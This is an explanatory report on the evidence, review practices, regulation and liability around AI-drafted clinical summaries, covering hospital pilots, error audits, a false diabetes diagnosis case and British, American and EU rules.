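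Stanford tested the optional arrangement with MedAgentBrief, the workflow that builds up a hospital course one note at a time. The pilot ran from 1 August to 11 October 2025 on a 24-bed unit staffed by 11 hospitalists. Each night the software, now using Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a hospital course for every patient from the physicians' notes and emailed it to the physician in charge. Physicians could ignore the emails, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. The software produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used text from them in the discharge summaries for 219 of those discharges (57%).

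A feedback form came with the drafts, and the physicians returned 100 ratings of the unedited text:

| Physician's rating | Number of drafts |
|---|---|
| Contains an omission | 25 |
| Contains an inaccuracy | 20 |
| Contains a hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Potential for mild harm | 11 |
| Potential for moderate harm | 1 |

In nine of the 11 mild cases, the physician thought harm was unlikely. In the moderate case, a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The draft did not mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment, or that the tablets were preventive, for an unrelated condition. Another doctor could have mistaken them for the rest of the treatment. Two independent investigators later concluded that the draft posed no risk.

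Many of the omissions had simple causes. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) lists events that happened after the overnight draft, laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, and details the model did not identify as important. A draft written at midnight can't include the next morning's scan, but generating the draft at the time of discharge would fix that problem.

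The physicians believed they were saving much more time than the record system's logs showed. TechTarget reports that over 65% perceived a saving, and that nearly a third put it at more than 15 minutes per summary. Of the seven physicians whose logs allowed a comparison, five spent less time per discharge summary than before the pilot, by up to 2.9 minutes, and two spent more, by up to 1.5 minutes. The 2.9-minute reduction, from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, could be due to chance, and even the original 10.7 minutes is less than the saving of more than 15 minutes that some physicians perceived.

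Stanford's researchers think the physicians overestimated the time they saved because revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. The logs may also be incomplete. They measured only time spent in the discharge summary, so they would miss any time saved on rereading notes beforehand and any time spent reading the draft in an email.

Ten physicians answered a survey before and after the pilot. Their average exhaustion score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 1.75 to 1.20, below the usual cutoff of 1.33 for clinically significant burnout, though two physicians' scores rose. Average mental workload fell slightly, which could be chance, and three physicians' workload rose.

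### Ratings without a comparison group

Every physician on the unit received the drafts, so nobody knows how exhaustion would have changed without them. The unit may have been quieter during the pilot, or the physicians may have enjoyed trying something new. High exhaustion scores also tend to move back towards the average on their own. With only ten people, a good month for two of them would noticeably change the result.

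The safety ratings have a different weakness, because the physicians chose which drafts to rate. They gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used, but on only 12 drafts from the 165 discharges where they used none. Suppose that 8% of the used drafts and 40% of the unused ones had some potential for harm. The 100 forms would then show about 12 such drafts, exactly as they did, but the share across all discharges would be:

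*(219 × 0.08 + 165 × 0.40) ÷ 384 ≈ 0.22*

The true share could therefore be nearly twice the share estimated from the forms. It could also be close to 12%, since physicians may have ignored many drafts only because they had already written their own summaries.

The forms also contain only the errors that a physician noticed. TechTarget quotes the researchers' conclusion that the omissions were identifiable during physician review, but any omission the physician missed would not be on a form. Nobody rated a draft as likely to cause severe harm, but this is only partly reassuring. If 3% of drafts had that potential, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

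All the ratings are of unedited drafts. The pilot did not measure how many errors remained in the 219 signed summaries, so it does not show how well the physicians' review worked. The pilot is much better evidence that physicians wanted the drafts, because they used most of them voluntarily. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, found them especially helpful for patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft alerted her to a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the stay but which the family doctor needed to know about.

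MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for six months after the pilot. Stanford turned it off in April 2026 to switch to a similar tool from the supplier of its record system. The pilot's error rates don't necessarily apply to that tool, and Stanford University reports that the researchers plan to develop a system for evaluating vendors' products.

### Drafts that a doctor has to sign

An emailed draft has no effect unless the physician uses it. If the tool puts its text directly into the discharge summary, an error stays there unless someone removes it. Requiring a doctor's signature doesn't change this, since the doctor can sign without checking.

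Imperial College Healthcare has chosen the second arrangement, in which a clinician reviews and edits the draft before signing it off. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a larger test of the trust's tool that followed the nine-case one. The test covered 1,294 real hospital stays, half with a summary by GPT-4o-mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors, who did not know which was which, approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

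The result suggests the drafts are a good starting point, though some contained incorrect information. The Imperial team still has to test how the summaries work in practice and is developing ways to audit them.

A tool at Chelsea and Westminster, another London hospital group, has been in use since August 2025 and may spread through the NHS's national data platform. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that the platform's team promised doctors' representatives that human sign-off would be the final step. The British Medical Association remained concerned about the speed of the rollout, and the Royal College of GPs asked for an independent safety evaluation, including tests in high-pressure environments. The request is sensible because sign-off is likely to be weakest on a busy ward with patients waiting for beds.

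*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the eye hospital of University Medical Center Freiburg, where software suggested text for the conclusion of a discharge letter. A supervising senior physician then checked the letter as a second reader, and the researchers counted the revisions this check made necessary. Any hospital where senior physicians check letters in this way could easily collect the same figure. But a fall in revisions could mean that the letters had improved or that the supervisor was reading them less carefully.

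### Summaries that nobody files

Doctors don't sign summaries that they read on screen before a visit, so the software has no natural point at which to require a check. Stanford's ChatEHR works this way, and the hospital relies on controls before and after use.

When the chat window opened in September 2025, about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians were eligible to use it. They first had to watch a training video about its features, how to write prompts and the need to verify answers before making decisions. Shah and colleagues report that 1,075 people completed the training and became routine users. Of 114 who answered a question about the video, 99 said it had prepared them. This measures their confidence, which is a poor guide to whether they could find errors.

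Users who press the thumbs-down button in the chat window can also describe the error, which can alert the team to a new kind of failure. Two thirds of the ratings are positive, but only about 5% of users leave any.

Stanford's fixed-task automations have stronger controls. Staff rerun the reference set when the model changes. They also periodically re-extract some reference patients' records and compare them with the stored versions. This can detect a fault in data retrieval or a change in how clinicians document care, either of which could degrade the summaries even if the model hasn't changed.

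The team counts errors in samples of the chat window's summaries. In July 2025, during the pilot, an automated check found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. The researchers presented the pilot's findings in August to the hospital's leaders, who approved the wider launch. The rate hardly changed after the launch, averaging 2.33 across 719 sampled summaries. Stanford knowingly released a tool that makes errors and relied on its users to verify the output. This is defensible for a tool that helps doctors search the record, but only if they verify what it produces.

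Sampling is good at measuring common errors and poor at finding rare ones. If one summary in 1,000 contained a particular dangerous error, a sample of 719 would have about a 51% chance of including even one example:

*1 − 0.999⁷¹⁹ ≈ 0.51*

A random sample also contains few summaries from a small specialty. A hospital could sample more heavily from new wards, long records and unusual patients, where earlier tests give the least information about the error rate.

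Audits of vendors' tools can produce much worse figures. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint about Epic's inpatient summariser in a group of seven hospitals. The researchers built a detector that splits summaries into small units of content and ran it on 671 summaries. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary.

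The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of units, but that test covered only five summaries. If the 3% it got wrong were all false alarms, the true error rate would be about 9%, and if they were all missed errors, it would be about 15%, both of which are high. The summaries also drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Much of a record is repetition, so Yesil Science's description of this as cherry-picking seems too harsh, but the low share would matter if the other 94% contained anything important.

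Variation in the summaries makes review harder to organise. When the researchers generated summaries again and compared 385 pairs, only 38% of the pairs had identical meaning. Two doctors could therefore read different summaries of the same patient. To investigate a mistake later, a hospital has to store the exact text each doctor saw, even though nobody filed it.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

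General practices in Britain receive large numbers of hospital letters, and many delegate condensing them to medical summarisers, who usually aren't doctors. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, describes a case in which a summariser's check failed.

A healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his record with him. They found a summary generated by Annie, a tool made by Anima Health. It dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and breathlessness, probably caused by heart disease, and type 2 diabetes diagnosed the previous year, and it listed medications with doses. The summarised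 letter had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble also said that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing it.

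The reviewer in this case caught the error, but the software then let the uncorrected text into the record. Training people to look harder would not have prevented that. The software could discard the original text as soon as someone starts to edit it, or show the final text again and ask for confirmation before adding a new diagnosis. Checking this summary against a list of real hospitals would have stopped it before anyone read it.

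The address looks like placeholder text from a sample document, so the model may not have been working from the patient's real letter. This is a guess, since Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions. Either way, human error alone is an unconvincing explanation, because an NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

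Once the false diagnosis was in the record, other people and systems could treat it as fact, which presumably led to the screening invitation. A later AI summary could have repeated the diabetes diagnosis, and anyone checking the summary against the record would have found support for it.

The patient and a nurse discovered the error because a letter happened to arrive the day before an appointment. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, that patients are often the ones who notice errors by scribes, a related tool. But patients can only notice errors in what they see, and an older patient with several illnesses might well have gone to the screening without asking why.

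One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that filing letters can cause harm, even though it is clerical work. Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, the category for low-risk products, and Anima Health was seeking registration in the stricter Class IIa.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

A draft saves time only if checking and correcting it takes less time than doing the job without it. Sceptics argue that a proper check means reading the notes, which leaves little time to be saved. Supporters reply that busy doctors never read everything, and that a draft helps them decide what to read.

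The sceptics' calculation is hard to dispute if doctors have to look up every statement in a summary. At 30 seconds each, checking the 60 statements in an average summary from the seven-hospital audit would take half an hour. A doctor who knows the patient doesn't need to look up most of them, which may explain how some Stanford physicians could save a few minutes.

Kyoto University Hospital compared editing AI drafts with writing from scratch in a randomised trial, reported by Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*. Seventeen physicians wrote a discharge summary and a referral for each of six simulated eye patients. Eight edited drafts from an AI tool and nine wrote from scratch, using the same templates. Discharge summaries took over seven minutes to write from scratch, and 59 seconds less with a draft. Referrals took under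 three minutes from scratch, and 53 seconds more with a draft. Both differences could be due to chance, but the pattern is plausible. Checking a short document can easily take longer than writing it, especially when the physician has just finished the discharge summary for the same patient, as in this trial.

Eye specialists who did not know how each document had been written scored its quality out of 10:

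| Version | Discharge summary | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| AI draft edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Unedited AI draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Edited AI drafts scored highest and unedited ones lowest, so editing improved the drafts. Edited drafts also scored higher than documents physicians wrote alone, but the difference was statistically significant only for referrals, not for discharge summaries. Only one specialist rated each document, some raters had written the simulated records, and the hospital's eye department had helped develop the tool. Still, the trial suggests that a hospital might get better documents from edited AI drafts without saving any time.

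The measured time saving from chart summaries before a visit is small. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* followed 17 outpatient clinicians for six months. Their average time reviewing the record fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, which would save six minutes over a day of 20 visits. The clinicians who had spent longest on review saved the most. The tool may have helped them more than others, or their times could have fallen anyway, as unusually high times tend to do. The study had no comparison group.

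The most favourable evidence is a meta-analysis, *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, which combined 17 studies that counted reviewing and editing time. Overall, AI tools reduced documentation time significantly. However, the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one tool. They were also lopsided in a way that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

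Good AI drafts don't necessarily save physicians time or effort. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of 24 reports. On a scale where 5 meant the same as their usual work, they rated the quality at 4.86 and the time and effort saved at 4.79. According to the researchers, there was little saving because the physicians could not delegate their clinical responsibility and had to review the reports carefully however good the text was.

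When a doctor tells a model to revise a draft, the doctor needs to check the new version, because the model can alter a correct sentence while fixing a wrong one. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, by correcting AI drafts directly, or by telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors.

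Hospitals also have a financial interest in optimistic estimates. Stanford values the time saved by the ChatEHR chat window at about $2.2 million a year, assuming that 100 people a day run three queries each and save ten minutes per query. If they spent six of those ten minutes on verification, the value would fall to about $0.9 million. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such tools often save time in fragments too short to use for anything else.

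Physicians may reasonably want the drafts even if they save no time, since starting from a draft is less tiring than starting from a blank page. According to epocrates, the MedAgentBrief researchers warn that this benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients. Doctors would also have less time for review, so a hospital could lose the safety benefit as well.

### When lighter review might be enough

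If full checking takes as much time as the tool saves, a hospital can accept that, stop using the tool, or decide that some summaries need less checking. Clinicians seem divided on the last option. In the seven-hospital survey that Yesil Science described, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

Setting the level of review by task seems the simplest approach. A summary that helps a doctor find an old scan is less risky than a discharge summary, because the doctor will look at the scan itself. But the London case suggests that how routine a task seems is a poor guide to its risk. A better guide is whether anyone will look at the original information before an error can affect the patient's care.

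A hospital can also grade the review within a single summary. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that summaries identify their source documents and dates, separate documented facts from the model's interpretation, and permit verification of high-risk items. One way to divide the work would be:

| Content | Check |
|---|---|
| New diagnoses, allergies, drug doses, blood thinners | Open the source every time |
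| Pending results and follow-up | Search the record, even if the draft mentions none |
| Reasons for stopping or changing a treatment | Compare with the note from that day |
| Uneventful days and routine observations | Read through for anything odd |

The second row is essential because most of the dangerous errors in the San Francisco discharge study were omissions, which a reviewer will not find by checking only the high-risk statements in a draft.

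Lighter review would make sense only within a tool's tested scope, and only if supported by evidence about the summaries physicians have signed. A low error rate in drafts isn't enough, because physicians may become less careful as errors become rarer. The most convincing test would randomly assign summaries to full or lighter review. Independent clinicians would then compare the signed summaries with the whole record and count the remaining serious errors, including omissions.

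Such a trial would need about 2,400 summaries in each group, assuming that serious errors remain in 2% of summaries after full review and that the hospital wants to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. This calculation uses conventional statistical settings (a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power). At 36 minutes to read each patient's notes, the checking would take roughly 2,900 hours. That is less than twice the time that clinicians spent labelling statements for VeriFact, and several hospitals could share the work. The 100 ratings from MedAgentBrief are far too few to rule out an increase of that size.

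Even a favourable result would apply only to the model, prompt, selection of notes and kind of patient in the trial. A hospital should therefore return to full review when any of these changes. Even without changes, it should keep checking a random sample of summaries in full. For example, a hospital that signs 400 summaries a month could check 20 of them each month. If the share with serious errors rose from 2% to 10%, a month's sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one. A smaller rise could take many months to detect.

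## Who is answerable for a signed summary

Under most official guidance, AI-written clinical text is provisional until a clinician has reviewed it, and the clinician who approves it is then answerable for it. Regulators rely on this review when they decide whether the software is a medical device, and a vendor will probably point to it if a patient is harmed.

Much of the guidance concerns ambient scribes. The reasoning mostly carries over to summaries of the record, although these are harder to review.

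### The "drafting fiction"

In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems. Thirteen dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-written records, and the other 61 with related matters such as privacy, medical devices and professional duties. The shared rule is that machine-written text counts as a mere draft until a clinician approves it. Atiku calls this rule a "drafting fiction". The term compares it to a legal fiction, a convention that lets an institution treat something as settled, and doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith.

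The documents apply the rule in different ways. Royal Devon, an English hospital trust, promises patients in a leaflet that clinicians will always review the notes. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health expects clinicians to confirm that the content is "true, accurate, and complete". New Zealand's medical council warns doctors that they can't transfer their registration to an AI system. Ontario's privacy commissioner wants the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. Blocking disclosure is more useful than promising a review, but it would not have helped in the London diabetes case, where the reviewer saved the wrong version.

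Few of the 13 direct documents indicate how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect the time for it. The documents also leave open whether the clinician should compare the text with memory, a transcript, the audio or the patient's own account. Checking a chart summary could involve thousands of pages. A doctor who skims the draft and one who spends half an hour in the notes could both claim to have followed the guidance. The documents also rarely define when an error becomes a reportable incident, so a doctor might correct the same mistake every week without the vendor learning of it.

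Atiku did all the coding alone. A second pass through the sources removed 344 of the 714 original findings that a document covered a given topic, which shows that the coding was careful but also that it required a lot of judgement. The study excluded advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association, which may well include practical tips on checking. Its search closed in May 2026, so it missed an important change in British policy that July.

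The gap it describes remains, however. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders written jointly with the medical device regulator, makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the output. It asks hospital boards to train staff and consider automation bias, but does not mention time for the review.

### The case for the rule

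There are good reasons to hold the signer responsible. The signer has often treated the patient and may know things that no note contains. Medicine also worked this way long before AI. Senior doctors answer for care recorded in trainees' notes, and clinicians have always had to correct dictated letters. Naming one responsible person helps patients, because otherwise the hospital, the software vendor and the company behind the model could each blame the others. Doctors who expected to share the blame might check less carefully.

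Supervising a model is only partly like supervising a trainee. A trainee has usually met the patient, can explain why something is missing from a note and is personally answerable for mistakes. A supervisor also learns which trainees need watching. None of this is true of a model, and its behaviour can change when the vendor updates it. Testers at an NHS digital centre in south-west England, whose report is among Atiku's documents, found errors in summaries from every scribe they tried and changes in suppliers' accuracy over time. Atiku adds that generated errors are fluent and plausible, whereas dictation errors are often recognisable as errors.

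The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician the "final filter" but cautions that people do not always review effectively or consistently. This fits the evidence on how much physicians miss, so the rule works best when the signer knows the patient.

Atiku proposes to define a reasonable check, protect time for it and monitor the errors, without relieving clinicians of the duty. That seems right, because a hospital that relies on signatures should at least know how many minutes it allows for each one.

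### How summarising can make software a medical device

Medical device law gives manufacturers duties that makers of ordinary office software don't have. In Great Britain, a product's status depends on three steps:

1. The manufacturer sets out the product's intended purpose in its instructions, labelling and advertising.
2. If that purpose includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, the product is a medical device.
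3. The device then gets a class according to risk. Software that allows direct diagnosis, which includes supplying decisive information for one, is usually Class IIa and needs certification by an approved outside body. Most other software is Class I and does not.

A transcript reproduces what people said, and a clinician can easily verify it, but a summary involves choosing what matters. If a summary leaves out a patient's kidney disease, the next doctor may prescribe a harmful drug, so the software can influence treatment even when no one uses it for advice. NHS England's guidance of April 2025 used similar reasoning to treat transcription alone as probably outside medical device law and generative summarising as probably inside it. NHS Scotland went further that July, and expected summarising tools to be at least Class I devices and often Class II.

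The opposing argument is that documenting care is administrative work, even when the result is useful to a doctor. An electronic textbook also helps doctors make diagnoses, but the software that displays it has no medical purpose of its own.

### Britain's change of position

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), adopted the second view on 29 July 2026. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains it through nine examples, including these:

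| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| The same software, advertised as guiding diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for a clinician to edit | No |
| Offers optional "insights" with suggested diagnoses, under a disclaimer | Yes |
| Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |
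| Files its own transcripts and orders tests without review | Yes |

The third row describes what many hospital-course tools do. The guidance covers products with voice technology, so it does not strictly apply to a summariser without a microphone. But the same legal definition of a medical device applies to both, so removing the microphone would probably not turn a product into one.

This reverses what hospitals heard in 2025. According to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors locally, NHS England's notice of June 2025 required at least Class I status for any voice product that summarised consultations, and made the organisation or the individual clinician liable for using a non-compliant product. NHS England published the third version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* on the same day as the MHRA's decision. The guidance now refers readers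 to the MHRA on device status, so the 2025 document is no longer correct for England.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that these tools act as "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include. The college expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospital trusts. It also objects to the weight the decision gives to marketing, since similar products could end up under different rules. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates similarly complain that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

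Summary tools that are not regulated as medical devices still face some oversight. NHS safety standards apply to all digital products, so suppliers and hospitals must both document the risks. No independent test has been lost, because Class I status never required outside certification. But device manufacturers must also monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Without that duty, the regulator is less likely to notice when the same error occurs in 20 hospitals.

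The attention to marketing gives vendors that want to avoid device rules a reason not to exaggerate. But under the guidance, unintended output does not in itself give a product a new purpose, although manufacturers should design their products to prevent it. A summariser that suggests specialist follow-up as a feature is therefore a device, but one that invents a neurology appointment by mistake may not be, even though the mistake is surely worse for the patient.

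### Intended purpose and intended scope

A product's legal purpose can be much broader than the range of cases it was tested on. A vendor can describe a tool as "drafting discharge summaries for clinician review" even if it has tested the tool only on adults with short stays. Whether the tool counts as a medical device depends on that description, so a hospital can't infer from the absence of a device label how the tool performs on newborns or in Welsh.

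Hospitals have to find this out for themselves. NHS England advises them to ask suppliers about rates of errors and omissions. Its supplier registry also requires evidence of real-world benefit in the NHS care setting where a product will be used. This requirement is probably the closest the current arrangements come to a scope test, but suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

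A product's status can also change after purchase if the manufacturer adds a feature. A clinician can use it beyond its purpose by asking it for a diagnosis, so NHS England expects suppliers to build in safeguards. Its letter to hospital leaders recommends contracts that let hospitals monitor performance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates the underlying model.

In all its non-device examples, the MHRA also assumes that a clinician reviews the output. In the London case, a medical summariser was responsible for that review, and the guidance has no example of this arrangement.

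More changes may follow. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes recommendations published on 10 September by a commission that the agency set up. New AI models would start under close supervision, and AI medical devices would be monitored continuously for as long as they are in use. The government has promised a formal response. But a summariser that isn't a device might not be monitored unless the government extends the recommendation to cover it.

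### American rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about care.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

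Source links help meet the last condition. A plain summary may contain no recommendations. The Act separately exempts administrative software and electronic records, but the records exemption doesn't cover functions meant to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. British regulators faced the same problem of telling condensing from interpreting.

The FDA loosened its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A summariser that gives no advice is even less like the products the agency worries about, so many summarisers probably reach hospitals without FDA review. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the American hospital group MedStar Health, told HealthDay (2026) that no federal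 safeguard exists for vetting scribe software.

A different federal office sets the requirements for electronic record systems. It has proposed dropping the requirements for user-centred design testing, in which developers try out their products with doctors and nurses, and for the "model card", which shows clinicians how an AI tool was designed, trained and tested. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the proposal was still in the regulatory process when HealthDay reported on it in May.

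Supporters argue that the old rules burdened developers and slowed innovation, and officials point out that few clinicians opened the cards. The American Hospital Association wants to keep the cards because they explain how a tool was evaluated and how it should be used. Unlike critics of the proposal on testing, Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, which makes record systems, thinks companies would still have to test with users but would no longer have to report the results.

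Low use by clinicians is a weak reason to drop model cards. A doctor with a waiting patient has no time to study training data, but the people who choose a hospital's software do, and a model card is an obvious place for them to look up the software's intended scope.

### The Pieces settlement

Texas used consumer protection law instead of device law. In September 2024, its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, but the attorney general's investigation found that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals.

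The settlement requires Pieces to make certain disclosures for five years. If Pieces advertises a measure of its software's accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. It must also tell customers about the data and models behind its products, their intended use, their known limitations and any misuse that could harm patients. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

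An explanation of the method would have exposed the problem with such a figure. The rate means little without a definition of "severe" and a unit, such as a sentence or a summary. It is also very hard to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations at all, they would have to check about 300,000 units to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000:

*(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000*

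At the pace of the clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact, checking that many would take around 36,500 hours.

The settlement binds only one company, and no court ruled on whether the claims were unlawful. Still, its disclosure list is a useful set of questions for a hospital to ask any vendor.

### European rules

The European Union's device regulation is stricter than Britain's once software counts as a device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so it needs outside certification. It moves to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A vendor can argue that a summariser only handles documents and has no medical purpose, but if that argument fails, the software is unlikely to qualify as Class I. The EU regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, so a company selling across the United Kingdom has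 to consider both systems.

Device status also affects which rules apply to a tool under the EU's AI Act. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs outside certification. Its provider then has duties concerning risk management, data quality, records and human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties for AI in regulated products until August 2028, but device law still applies in the meantime. The provider of a summariser that is not a device may never have these duties.

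### How liability may fall

Suppose a draft leaves out that doctors stopped a patient's blood thinner because of a stomach bleed. A hospital doctor signs the summary, the family doctor restarts the drug, and the patient bleeds again. To win a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. Three parties could be answerable:

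| Party | Argument for holding it liable | Question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Signed a summary that the record would have shown to be incomplete | How thorough a check a reasonable doctor must make |
| Hospital | Chose the tool, set the workload and owes the patient safe care | Whether too little time for review is itself negligent |
| Vendor | Supplied a faulty tool or overstated its accuracy | Whether the physician's signature shifts responsibility away from the vendor |

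NHS England calls liability for AI "complex and largely uncharted" and notes that there is little case law. The middle column therefore contains arguments rather than settled law, and courts have not yet answered the questions in the right column.

English courts usually ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and whether that practice is logical. If most doctors come to skim AI drafts, a careless doctor might be able to defend skimming as normal practice. A judge could still find skimming illogical, given the evidence that omissions are hard to spot without opening the notes. The patient's lawyer could also easily argue that searching the record for the drug's name might have revealed the bleed in a minute.

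In England, the hospital's position is clearer than the vendor's. A trust has a duty of care to its patients that it cannot delegate. NHS England warns that liability may therefore default to the trust if nobody else is clearly responsible, or if the supplier has too little insurance. The trust could still sue the supplier, so their contract matters a great deal. Trusts also normally pay compensation for their employees' negligence, so a hospital doctor who signs a bad summary may be more at risk of a complaint to the medical regulator than of having to pay compensation personally.

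A vendor will reply that it sold a drafting tool, warned customers to check the output and had no control over the person who signed. That defence is strongest when the summary contains a false statement that a quick check would have exposed. It is weaker if the software never retrieved the note about the bleed and gave no sign that anything was missing, because then nothing in the draft would have alerted even a careful reader.

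Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and its maker can be liable for injury from a defect without proof of negligence. Courts will have to decide whether an omission from a summary counts as a defect when the tool's instructions require review. Much else still depends on national law, so *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), by the National Ethics Councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy, treats each country's liability model separately.

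The software can't be a defendant in England and Wales. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm update, reports that a legal taskforce chaired by a senior judge has confirmed that AI has no legal personality there. The taskforce was also preparing a full statement on liability for harm caused by AI, which could guide courts but wouldn't bind them.

The British commission on AI regulation favours shared responsibility, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. England's health safety investigators are also studying how people understand accountability for voice tools, locally and nationally. Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS* gives summer 2027 as the expected date for their findings. Until courts or legislators decide more, a hospital can reduce the uncertainty by keeping the draft, the text sent to the model and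 the doctor's edits, which show at which step the bleed was omitted.

### Telling patients

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of these, 81% wanted health professionals to tell them about an AI scribe and ask for consent before using it. Another 11% wanted a way to opt out but didn't want to be asked every time. Among the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of any AI scribe. Many of their clinicians may not have used one, so this figure doesn't show how often clinicians used a scribe without telling patients.

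Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that, under NHS England's guidance, clinicians don't need explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care but must be open about it. The privacy commissioner in Saskatchewan, Canada, expects express written consent and asks clinics whether they have staff to take notes by hand if a patient refuses. Australia's safety commission accepts posters in the waiting room.

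Most of these rules exist because AI scribes record consultations. A chart summariser records nothing new, and patients already expect doctors to read their notes, so the case for asking permission each time is weaker. Telling patients is still worthwhile, because a patient who knows that software drafted a discharge summary has a reason to read it closely. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content.

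California's disclosure law treats an AI-generated message that a clinician has reviewed as if the clinician had written it. Since 2025, health facilities there have had to label AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information and explain how to reach a human. They need not do either if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Even a hasty review therefore lets a facility omit the warning that might have prompted the patient to look for mistakes.

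A label on the summary would be more useful than a poster. Manitoba's health service, for example, tells clinicians to mark notes with the name of the scribe that generated them. Adding the name of the person who checked the text and a phone number to call about errors would take one more line.

### Correcting the record

One patient told Healthwatch England that an AI summary had given them a wrong diagnosis, which they recognised because they worked in healthcare. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Such accounts come from people who chose to answer a survey, so they can't show how common these errors are. Records also contained mistakes before AI. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports another Healthwatch survey, which was not about AI.

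Patients can challenge an error under general privacy law. In Britain and the EU, they can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data. In the United States, they can ask a provider to amend the record, which the provider normally has 60 days to act on. The provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement.

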